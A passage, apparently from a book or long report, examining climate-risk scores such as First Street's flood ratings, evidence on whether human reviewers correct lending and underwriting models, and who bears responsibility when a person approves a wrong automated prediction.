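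First Street has not answered in court, so its defence has to come from its other statements. It says that its flood and wildfire models build on published, peer-reviewed research. Its advertising sometimes went further. In July 2023 it described its hurricane wind models as peer-reviewed, although its scientists did not submit the paper on them to a journal until August. The journal published the paper that November, so the claim was premature but not baseless. Peer reviewers check methods, though, and could not check the score of every house in the country. A buyer who sees "peer-reviewed" next to one house's score may not realise this.

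The company has a better argument about the federal maps. It acknowledges that it finds more than twice as many properties at risk of a 100-year flood as the government does, and attributes the difference largely to small waterways and tributaries. FEMA's studies often skip these, so a more complete map ought to show more properties at risk. Yu (2026) points out in *Not in a FEMA Flood Zone?* that nobody requires flood insurance outside FEMA's high-hazard zones. A buyer who relies only on the federal map could therefore be uninsured when the house floods.

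Many of the owners who complained said their houses had never flooded. First Street replied to one that heavy rain may become worse or more frequent over the next 30 years, so a dry history doesn't rule out a high score. MSCI's *Every Financial Decision Should Account for a Changing Climate* (2026) likewise tells financial institutions that relying on historical data misprices a changing risk. Another owner objected that his neighbour had a low score although both houses got the same rain, but water collects in low places, and a foot of height can decide which house floods.

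Buyers lose money when nobody tells them about a real risk. For the house on the river bend, the expected annual loss of $720 has a present value of $14,400 at a discount rate of 5%, which is roughly what a buyer would overpay if the price didn't reflect the flood risk. If the house were safe and a false score led buyers to deduct the same amount, the seller would lose $14,400. Sellers are far more likely to complain, because they notice when offers don't come, while a buyer who was never warned may not learn of the risk until the house floods.

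The Nebraska Attorney General's Office argues that First Street profits from high scores because frightened people want more climate data. But First Street's clients also include banks and insurers, and an insurer that relies on inflated scores will charge too much and lose customers. First Street therefore has a commercial reason to be accurate for clients who can compare its predictions with their own losses, which home buyers looking at a free score can't do.

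State governments disagree about the scores' value. Connecticut's insurance department worked with First Street to offer residents free assessments of their homes, according to Claims Journal. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, had concerns about the company's marketing but warned that a suit like Florida's could discourage the supply of climate-risk data in general. She said scientific models "can disagree without being willfully deceptive".

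### Did the scores stop houses from selling?

Both states cite Zillow's analysis of homes listed in June 2024. The figures below show how many had sold by March 2025, with the Florida figures from Diario Las Américas:

| | Low flood risk | High flood risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71% | 52% | 19 points |
| Florida | 56% | 35% | 21 points |

The gap alone doesn't show that the scores put buyers off. Zillow found that high-risk homes had been less likely to sell since at least 2018, when its data begin, two years before First Street's scores became public and six years before they appeared on Zillow. Even without a score, buyers can see a nearby river, and their lender may require flood insurance. The homes in the analysis had also been on sale for about three months before Zillow displayed any scores, although buyers could find the scores elsewhere.

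Location probably matters too. Even low-risk homes sold much less often in Florida than in the country as a whole. If high-risk homes are concentrated in slow markets like Florida, part of the national gap reflects the local market rather than flood risk. A slow state market can't explain the gap within Florida, but the high-risk homes there may also cost more to buy or insure.

Zillow reported that the gap had widened in recent years. The scores could have contributed to this, but so could rising insurance premiums. If, for example, the gap had been 14 points before the scores appeared and 19 afterwards, the scores might explain some of the 5-point increase, but they could hardly explain the original 14.

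A better test would take houses whose scores changed when First Street updated its model and compare their sales with those of similar houses nearby whose scores stayed the same. One owner complained that a house's flood score had jumped from 1 to 8 in about a year although nothing at the property had changed. If a few thousand houses with raised scores then sold more slowly than their neighbours, the scores would be the likely reason.

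Some sellers have very likely lost a sale because of the scores. One told the Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints, that he had lost four. But Realtor.com's *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026) reports that shoppers in some of the most expensive markets still consider high-risk homes over safer ones nearby. Realtor.com has an interest in that finding because it has displayed the scores on its listings.

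### What each party controlled

| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| First Street | The data, the calculation, the advertising and the policy on corrections | How prominently a website displayed the score |
| Website | Whether to show the score, where, and beside what other information | The calculation |
| Seller | Evidence about the house, such as its floor height and flood history | The public score |
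| Buyer | Whether to investigate before deciding | What First Street and the website left out |

First Street bears most of the responsibility for errors it could have flagged. Its model gave the Haldane family's house in Asheville, North Carolina, a flood score of 10 out of 10, but the house stayed dry during Hurricane Helene, which destroyed homes across the city. After the family complained, First Street wrote that the house was in an "area of known limitation within our model" and that the company had "reduced confidence" in the result. It then removed the rating. If First Street already knew about the limitation when it published the score, it could have warned buyers then.

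Zillow could not recalculate a score, but it chose to display scores next to the price and number of bedrooms. When a New York couple sued Zillow and First Street over a loss on a home sale, Zillow argued in a court filing that the scores were "not a statement of verifiable fact" but a forecast. That argument is consistent with Zillow's earlier promotion of the tool, because a forecast can still be critical to a buyer's decision. But buyers can easily mistake a forecast for a fact when it appears in a list of facts about the house.

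Sellers could respond with their own evidence. Some in Florida posted FEMA's flood maps on their listings, according to WLRN. A buyer could ask about past floods, get an insurance quote or pay $600 for a survey of the floor height, a small expense when buying a $400,000 house. But buyers don't do this for every house on a website, and a buyer who skips all the houses with high scores won't check any of those.

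Even if Nebraska wins, sellers may not recover their losses. The state wants the court to stop the disputed practices, impose fines and make First Street return money it acquired through them. Suppose a seller accepted $20,000 less for her house because of a false score. The buyer saved that money, and First Street never received it, so the seller would need some other form of compensation, which the court might not order.

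### Removing, qualifying or correcting a score

Removing the scores helps sellers whose scores are wrong but hurts buyers of houses that do flood. Zillow's link is a compromise, although buyers who don't click on it see no warning. If every public website dropped the scores, professional investors would still have access to them, since MSCI bought First Street to supply financial firms with its data. Those firms would then have an even larger advantage over a family buying its first home. Letting individual sellers opt out wouldn't work well, because those with high scores would have the most reason to do so, and buyers might soon assume that a missing score was a bad one.

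Florida's attorney general wants First Street to disclose that its reports are subjective and uncertain, and that other credible sources may contradict them. Putting the same disclaimer on every listing might protect First Street from lawsuits, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose between two houses. A specific warning would be more useful, such as one telling the Haldanes' buyers that the model was unreliable in that area.

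Websites could also show when models give different results. First Street gave John Simeone's house in New Hampshire a flood score of 9, while another company, HazardHub, predicted an extremely low flood risk. A buyer who saw both would know to investigate. But such differences may be common. The Climate Financial Risk Forum, a group of British regulators and financial firms, compared 13 data vendors in 2025 and found that some could rate a property as highly exposed to flooding while others rated it not exposed at all. If nearly every listing showed a range from "minimal" to "extreme", buyers would learn to ignore it.

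Simeone's score also linked to a report with a different address, a problem that no statement of uncertainty would have fixed. First Street corrected the address after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and the score fell from 9 to 7. The Haldanes got their rating removed after going to the press. The owner with the ditch complained to the Better Business Bureau, and First Street agreed to remove the property from its site and from property websites. First Street therefore makes exceptions to its rule, but these owners had to complain publicly or interest a journalist to get one.

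A formal procedure would give other owners the same chance. It should separate facts about the house from disagreements with the model. An owner can use a photograph or a surveyor's certificate to prove the address, the position of a ditch or the height of the floor, but not to prove that rainfall won't increase. In Simeone's case, correcting the address settled only the factual error. His house stands 60 feet above the nearest river, and he may well think that 7 is still too high. Some insurers already have to handle appeals against wildfire scores, but a company that publishes scores for home buyers differs from them because the seller isn't its customer.

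First Street already recalculates the risk for paying customers who enter their own details, so it would mainly need to check the evidence and publish the new result wherever the old one appears. It has good reason to insist on proof, because sellers gain from a lower score, and it would have to check some low scores itself, because sellers rarely complain about those. It would also have to act quickly, since a correction that takes three months is of little use to somebody whose house is on the market now. First Street could mark a score as disputed as soon as the owner sends credible evidence.

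This procedure would not have helped in the California neighbourhoods that alarmed Carter. The prediction looked implausible for the whole area, so the owners there may have had no error in their address or floor height to report. First Street could have found the problem without waiting for complaints by comparing its predictions with what had happened over the previous 40 years.

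## Do human reviewers correct a model's mistakes?

Letting an underwriter override a risk score helps only if she can tell wrong scores from right ones. She can err by accepting a bad recommendation (automation bias) or by rejecting a good one (algorithm aversion). Automation bias gets more attention, but experiments have found both.

The older evidence comes mostly from lay people. In experiments published in 2019 and 2021, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen had members of the public judge simulated cases, including loan applications, with the help of an algorithm's risk estimate. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 study found that the estimate changed how heavily people weighed risk against other aims, in ways that could undermine a policy even when predictions became more accurate. For example, someone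 deciding who gets a public loan might predict defaults better but still turn away the people the programme is meant to help.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people struggled to judge a model's accuracy or their own. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises policies that depend on human reviewers. But members of the public who take part in such studies have no training in lending and no career at stake, so their failures don't prove that a loan officer would do as badly.

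### Bankers with fair and biased advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested professionals instead. Most of these researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose borrowers, and the human resources staff chose workers.

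The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 right on average. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and they chose how much to repay. On average they repaid 108 units. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, and human resources staff earned money for each sum that one of their chosen workers had got right.

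About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

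The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Instead, they earned no more than colleagues who had no model.

This weak influence was still enough to reverse a gender bias. Without a model, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Although the professionals ignored too much good advice to benefit financially from it, they still followed enough biased advice to pass on the bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*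 (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

In one respect, the experiment probably makes the professionals look worse than they are. The researchers trained the models on the same applicants the professionals later judged, so the advice may have been better than it would be for new borrowers. Choosing between two strangers for a few euros also differs greatly from approving a mortgage. But the professionals had advantages that many real reviewers lack, including a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics and a clear statement of whether the model used gender.

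### How correct overrides can still lower accuracy

If a model is usually right, a reviewer can find many of its errors and still make the results worse. The software in the earlier example, which flagged bad roofs in aerial photographs, was right about 9,475 of 10,000 houses. Suppose that an underwriter now reviews every file. She corrects 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overturns only 4% of its right answers:

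| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 450 | 9,025 | 9,475 |
| Software wrong | 475 | 50 | 525 |
| Errors she corrects | 285 | 30 | 315 |
| Right answers she overturns | 18 | 361 | 379 |
| Right after her review | 717 | 8,694 | 9,411 |

The reviewer overrides the model 694 times, and 315 of those overrides are right. But the number of correct answers falls from 9,475 to 9,411. If she had reviewed only the flagged files, the number would have risen to 9,742.

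Her skill is the same for both sets of files, but the software is wrong much more often in the flagged ones. Let c be the share of wrong answers that a reviewer corrects and f the share of right answers that she overturns. Her overrides raise accuracy if

c ÷ f > right answers ÷ wrong answers.

For this underwriter, c ÷ f is 60 ÷ 4, or 15. The software is right about 450 of the flagged files and wrong about 475, a ratio below 1, so almost anyone who does better than chance will help. Among the other files the ratio is 9,025 ÷ 50, or about 180, and hardly any reviewer has a c ÷ f that high.

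Whether overrides are worthwhile depends on how much each error costs as well as how many errors there are. The bank in the mortgage example earns $6,000 if a borrower repays and loses $60,000 if he defaults. When a loan officer overrides the model to refuse loans, the bank comes out ahead if more than one in eleven of those applicants would have defaulted. When she overrides it to grant loans, the bank comes out ahead only if more than ten in eleven repay. The bank could therefore make money from overrides that turn away several borrowers who would have repaid for every one who would have defaulted, though the borrowers who would have repaid could reasonably consider their refusals mistakes.

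### What a lender knows that the model doesn't

Some of the best evidence for discretion comes from firms that offer trade credit, which means letting business customers pay later. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomized experiment with trade-credit lenders who used another company's credit-scoring model. The researchers gave half of the lenders a slider to adjust the model's score to reflect their own judgement.

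*Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when the slider led lenders to depart from the model's recommended credit line, late payment fell by more afterwards and customers placed bigger orders. A supplier may hear that a customer has won a large contract, or lost its main buyer, months before the news affects a credit file. Costello and colleagues let the lenders decide which scores to adjust, so the result supports letting people override a model when they have a reason, but it doesn't show that a lender would gain from reviewing every case.

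*The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides, describes a lender to small businesses in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that has tried three arrangements. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the model has processed every application and the officers have made the final decision. Comparing defaults across the three periods would not show which arrangement is best, because the pandemic and the wider economy changed too.

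Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, can see what loan officers thought they knew about borrowers because the officers wrote comments on the applications. According to a conference *Discussion* of the research, the comments mainly covered business prospects, support from the borrower's family, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or odd cash flows. An officer may judge a lawsuit differently, for example, after learning that the borrower was suing a customer who hadn't paid. However, the comments record only what officers believed, which may be wrong because borrowers have an incentive to reassure them.

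Research on public services offers more direct evidence that experienced staff can recognise a wrong score. Lee and colleagues describe a study of workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In a second study of child welfare screening, call screeners narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward from 20% with the algorithm alone to 9%.

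Human discretion doesn't always correct a model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues also describe a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges received a default recommendation based on risk scores. Judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

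### Where underwriters cost the lender money

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomized experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. A reduction of that size would lower a 10% default rate to about 9.3%. The experiment compared two separate processes, so it doesn't show how well the underwriters would have done if they had seen the algorithm's answer first.

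The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. This weakens the case for letting software handle the easy cases and sending the hard ones to staff. But cases can be hard for different reasons. When a file contains a lot of information, software may weigh it more consistently than a tired person does. When a file is nearly empty, the model has little data to use, and a phone call to the applicant may help more. An earlier presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites research suggesting that people can consider more nuanced information when a credit file is thin.

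The algorithm's advantage was also larger near underwriting thresholds where the underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. The presentation cites evidence that loan officers have an incentive to manipulate the information on an application so that the model approves it. If a lender pays its staff for each loan they approve, their overrides will probably favour approval, whatever they know about the borrower.

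Loan officers may make better use of a model's answer if they expect to question it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment from business professor Tian Lu's paper *The Power of Disagreement*. Officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. The article comes from Lu's own university, which has an interest in promoting his work.

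Encouraging staff to question a model is also different from encouraging them to disagree with it, because an officer can check a file carefully and conclude that the model was right. If a manager judged officers by how many recommendations they overturned, the officers would soon start overturning good ones.

### When the choice of score hardly matters

A homeowner could keep or lose his insurance policy depending on which of two wildfire models the insurer had bought. Lee and colleagues tested whether the choice of model similarly affected applicants to a highly selective American university in 2022.

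The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. They trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers were experienced professionals making real decisions.

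Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. The standard error was 0.33 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out substantial effects, but the interval includes an increase of one point. Because the officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants, an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

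The effect didn't grow steadily as the models disagreed more. Lee and colleagues break the results down by size of disagreement, but the signs are reversed for applicants whom the first model preferred. Correcting them still leaves no clear pattern. Showing reviewers the higher score appears to have helped applicants whose two scores were three points apart and hurt those whose scores were five points apart.

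The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it while allowing for its imprecision. The experiment doesn't show which. Neither would mean the officers were correcting the model's mistakes, because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

The officers also had a lot of freedom. The university used the score to help them decide which files needed attention, never as a cut-off, and they had essays and recommendation letters to read. By contrast, underwriters at an insurer with a fixed cut-off may not be allowed to act on their doubts about a score.

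Lee and colleagues report that higher risk scores in Virginia led judges to give longer sentences. However, the judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. In a randomized trial, giving judges a different score, for defendants awaiting trial, had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

### Time, and evidence the reviewer can check

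When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted one. They found that the court should have refused about 4% of the judgments and reduced the amount in 10%. They also found that 32% of the cases had errors the creditor should have corrected before the court granted judgment.

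The files average about 55 pages, so reading a whole file in four minutes would mean reading about 14 pages a minute. The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. That many take 2,000 hours at four minutes each and would take 5,000 hours at ten.

Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from an assistant built on a large language model, which marked each legal requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the relevant passages from the file.

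The assistant raised the students' average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by about 26%. These are their results for four of the seven requirements:

| What the students checked | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
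| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Whether the request matched the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though this could be due to chance.

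Students with and without the AI assistant may have done better than the court mainly because they had an explicit checklist and more than twice the court's usual time. The court rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough for rejection. Each group of students did eleven reviews of cases with such defects. Those without the assistant rejected eight, and those with it rejected nine. These numbers are very small, and students in an experiment may try harder than busy staff. But a checklist and more time might be a simpler way for a court to catch errors than buying the assistant and keeping the four-minute limit.

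An insurer could use the same method for facts about a house. Software can quote the inspection report that gives the age of a roof, and the underwriter can check the page. The method doesn't work for the prediction itself, because no page in the file will confirm that the annual chance of a fire is 1%. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on wrong recommendations, and other research in which pointing people to evidence reduced that reliance. A list of the factors behind a wildfire score may therefore make an underwriter more confident in the score without helping her find an error.

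### Warning the reviewer about an uncertain prediction

A lender could also treat uncertain predictions differently from the rest, and Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In selective abstention, the software hides its uncertain predictions and the loan officer decides those cases alone. In selective friction, it shows every prediction but marks the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. Sargeant and colleagues did a legal analysis using hypothetical cases, not an experiment, so they can identify what might go wrong but not how often it would.

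Hiding predictions could hurt applicants with thin or patchy credit histories, who are more likely to get uncertain ones and more often come from groups that lenders have historically excluded. They would wait longer and depend more on which officer happened to open the file. The officer would also lose a prediction that may still be informative. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that the flag is preferable legally, but are unsure whether it would improve decisions. An officer who sees a flag can do one of four things:

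| Uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuses | Other facts in the file confirm the risk | She defers to the model despite the flag |
| Low risk | Refuses | She knows something that the model doesn't | Prejudice, or dislike of any uncertainty |
| Low risk | Lends | Other facts in the file are reassuring | She accepts the prediction without checking |
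| High risk | Lends | She can fill the gaps in a short credit history | She favours the applicant |

Sargeant and colleagues are most concerned about cases where a loan officer refuses an applicant whom the model rated low risk. The flag is meant to protect people from bad predictions, but here it could lead to the refusal of a loan that the software would have approved. The lender can't tell from the decision alone whether the officer had a good reason, so the officer would need to record it.

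The flag also has to appear on the right cases. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted chance of default p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and it approaches 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. Flagging high-entropy cases works for their hypothetical lender, whose model rates an applicant as high risk if default is more likely than repayment. But the bank in the mortgage example refuses anyone with more than a 9.1% chance of default. An applicant with a 9% chance is very close to that cutoff, yet has an entropy of only 0.44. An applicant with a 50% chance would be flagged, although the bank would refuse the loan even if the true risk were half as high.

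Entropy is even less useful for wildfire. The two predictions for the house on the ridge, 0.4% and 1%, have entropies of about 0.04 and 0.08. Neither would trigger a flag, although the insurer's cut-off lies between the two predictions. It would be more useful to warn staff when a prediction is close to the cut-off. The insurer would also have to limit the number of warnings, because staff would probably stop reading them if every second file had one.

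### Finding out whether overrides work

None of these experiments involved insurance underwriters or town planners. The results for lenders are the closest guide, but a loan officer can question an applicant about her income, while an underwriter can't learn much about the chance of a fire by talking to the homeowner. An insurer would have to test its own staff to know whether their overrides help.

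Few reviewers find out how well they are doing. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment, who complained that they got no feedback on their decisions or the AI's. They also wanted more guidance about when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab recommends giving reviewers training, clear guidelines, and data on their performance and possible biases.

When a loan officer overrules the model, the bank can check her decision only if she grants the loan, because it then eventually learns whether the borrower repays. If she refuses an applicant whom the model would have accepted, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so her mistakes can go unnoticed for years. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of these refused applicants anyway, if it can afford the defaults.

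An insurer can find out within weeks whether an underwriter was right to override the software on a roof by sending an inspector. In the roof example, about 45% of the underwriter's overrides were right. If an inspector checked 100 of them at random and found a similar share, the underwriter's manager could tell her to review only the flagged files. The manager should also look at how much work an override takes. If agreeing with the software takes one click and disagreeing takes an hour of paperwork, a low override rate isn't evidence that the software is accurate.

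People learn much more slowly from experience with floods and fires. A planner who allows an exception to a flood rule could retire before a flood reaches the building. But she can find out within months whether the builder raised the floors to the height stated in the application.

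## Who is responsible when a person approves a wrong prediction?

Suppose the owner of the house on the river bend replaces the twenty-year-old roof in March. In June, his insurer's software grades the roof "poor" from a photograph that a survey plane took the previous October. The grade raises the house's risk score to 8 out of 10, the insurer's cut-off for non-renewal. An underwriter has three minutes for the file. Her screen shows the score and the grade, but she would have to open the photograph to see its date. She approves the non-renewal, and the owner pays another company $1,500 a year more.

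Several people could have prevented this:

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | The score and the roof grade | This decision |
| Manager | The cut-off and the three-minute limit | Both of these, and what the screen shows |
| Insurer's directors | How many owners had complained about similar errors | The supplier, and whether anyone inspects a roof before a non-renewal |
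| Model supplier | The date of every photograph | How often it takes new ones, and whether old ones carry a warning |
| Regulator | The insurer's general rules, but nothing about this house | What all insurers must check and tell owners |

The owner knew more about the roof than any of them, but nobody asked him.

### Causing, deserving blame, explaining and paying

When people ask who is responsible for the lost policy, they may be asking who caused it, who deserves blame, who must explain it or who must pay, and these questions can have different answers.

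The underwriter, the manager, the supplier and even the pilot of the survey plane all helped to cause the non-renewal. Nobody would blame the pilot, because to deserve blame a person must also have known what was wrong, or been able to find out, and have had a reasonable chance to act differently. The underwriter could have opened the photograph, but if that adds a minute to the three she spends on each file, she reviews 120 files in an eight-hour day instead of 160. She deserves some blame if she was free to slow down, but very little if the manager would have disciplined her for it.

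She can explain why she approved the recommendation, but only the manager can explain why the cut-off is 8, and only the supplier can explain why the photograph was eight months old. The insurer can compensate the owner whether or not anyone deserves blame. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out a similar distinction in law, where some forms of liability require only fairly simple causal control over what happened, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

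### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator by specifying how the machine behaves. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
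3. The maker of a learning machine can't fully predict its behaviour, which comes from examples or from experience in use. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and some machines go on learning after the sale.
4. The operator often can't supervise the machine either, because it has more information, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

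Matthias thinks that society won't give up such machines, so it has to find some new way of dealing with the gap.

He also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. He writes that having an expert confirm every diagnosis would be no solution, because anyone who could supply an expert for every machine wouldn't need the machine. The insurer is in a similar position. If its underwriters had time to examine every roof properly, it would have had much less reason to buy the software.

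But the third premise doesn't fit the roof case. The software may have graded the roof in the photograph correctly. The error arose because the photograph was old, and anyone at the insurer or the supplier could have predicted that some owners would replace their roofs between October and June. A simple rule that sends files with old photographs to an inspector would have caught the error. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning of its dangers, and a supplier that delivers roof grades without the dates of the photographs comes close to doing the same.

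His argument works better if the facts are different. Suppose the photograph was taken last week, but the software had learned to treat a new kind of grey shingle as a sign of wear. Nobody programmed that rule or could have found it by reading the code. The supplier could still have tested the software on a few hundred new roofs. If it did, and none of them had the grey shingles, it is hard to say who deserves blame for the first mistake, but much easier by the fiftieth complaint.

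Matthias doubts that statistics help here, since knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That is true, but a manager doesn't need to foresee a particular error to be responsible for it. In the earlier aerial-photograph example, 475 of the 925 flagged roofs were sound. A manager who knows this and sends all the notices anyway is responsible for the mistaken ones, even though he can't tell in advance which they are. Similarly, a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is responsible even though he couldn't have known which child he would hit.

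### Many hands

Responsibility is also hard to assign because several people had some control over the outcome. The underwriter trusted the score, the manager trusted the supplier, and the supplier assumed that the insurer would check old photographs. Each can truthfully say that the owner would have kept his policy if someone else had acted differently.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea in 1996 to the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine involved in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but reported that it had not, so the technician delivered more. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to identify the key people responsible.

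A person can be responsible for part of a harm, so nobody is excused just because many people contributed to it and none of them controlled all of it. A useful way to divide the blame is to compare what each person could have done and how much work it would have taken. The underwriter would have needed an extra minute on every file, every day, to catch the old photographs herself. The manager could have asked a programmer to put the date on the screen, which might have taken an afternoon and would have helped with every later file. If he knew that the photographs could be months old, or never asked, he deserves more blame than she does. If the supplier had told him that they were always current, the supplier deserves most of the blame.

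To make this comparison, an investigator has to know who decided what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex. The insurer can make this easier by recording, before anything goes wrong, who chose the cut-off, who set the time limit and what the supplier told them.

### Blaming the last person to touch the file

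When several people share control of an automated system, the blame each receives may not match the control they had. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also tolerated clogged filters for weeks because they didn't want to shut the reactor down.

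In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus knew that the sensors on this aircraft model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish points out that American aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

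Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, while rules and news reports still focus on the operator. Operators can therefore get more blame than their control justifies. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't claim that operators are always innocent.

The underwriter could easily become a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. Her name is on the approval, and the manager can say that she was free to reject the prediction. If he gave her a warning and reinstated the owner's policy but left the three-minute limit alone, the next underwriter would make the same mistake.

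The public would be less likely to blame her. In the Therac-25 case, most of the blame fell on the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after months of investigation, and partly because the technicians' only sign of a malfunction was patients' reports of pain. Wrong non-renewals also come to light slowly, one letter at a time, so a regulator may see the pattern before anyone hears of a particular underwriter. But unlike the technicians, she could have checked for an error by opening the photograph. If she had opened it, noticed the date and approved the non-renewal anyway to finish early, it would be reasonable to blame her.

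### What would count as control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define the control people need over a machine to remain responsible for what it does. They began with weapons that select their own targets, but wanted an account that would also cover other machines, such as self-driving cars. They argue that a person can be in the loop and still lack this control. She may be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

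They propose two conditions, both of which are necessary:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Given what they write about presence, that person must also have understood what the system could do.

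The insurer fails the tracking condition. It drops houses with bad roofs because they are more likely to suffer a loss. The owner removed that reason by replacing the roof in March, but the recommendation in June was the same as it would have been with the old roof. Newer photographs would help, and so would a rule that lets an owner's invoice for a new roof change the grade.

It also fails the tracing condition, although this is less obvious because the underwriter signed the decision. She didn't know how old the photographs could be. The manager knew how little time she had but had never asked about the photographs. The supplier's engineers understood the photographs but may not have known that a "poor" grade could lead to someone losing his policy. The insurer could fix this by requiring one manager to learn how the grades are produced and how underwriters use them, and by giving him the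 power to stop the notices.

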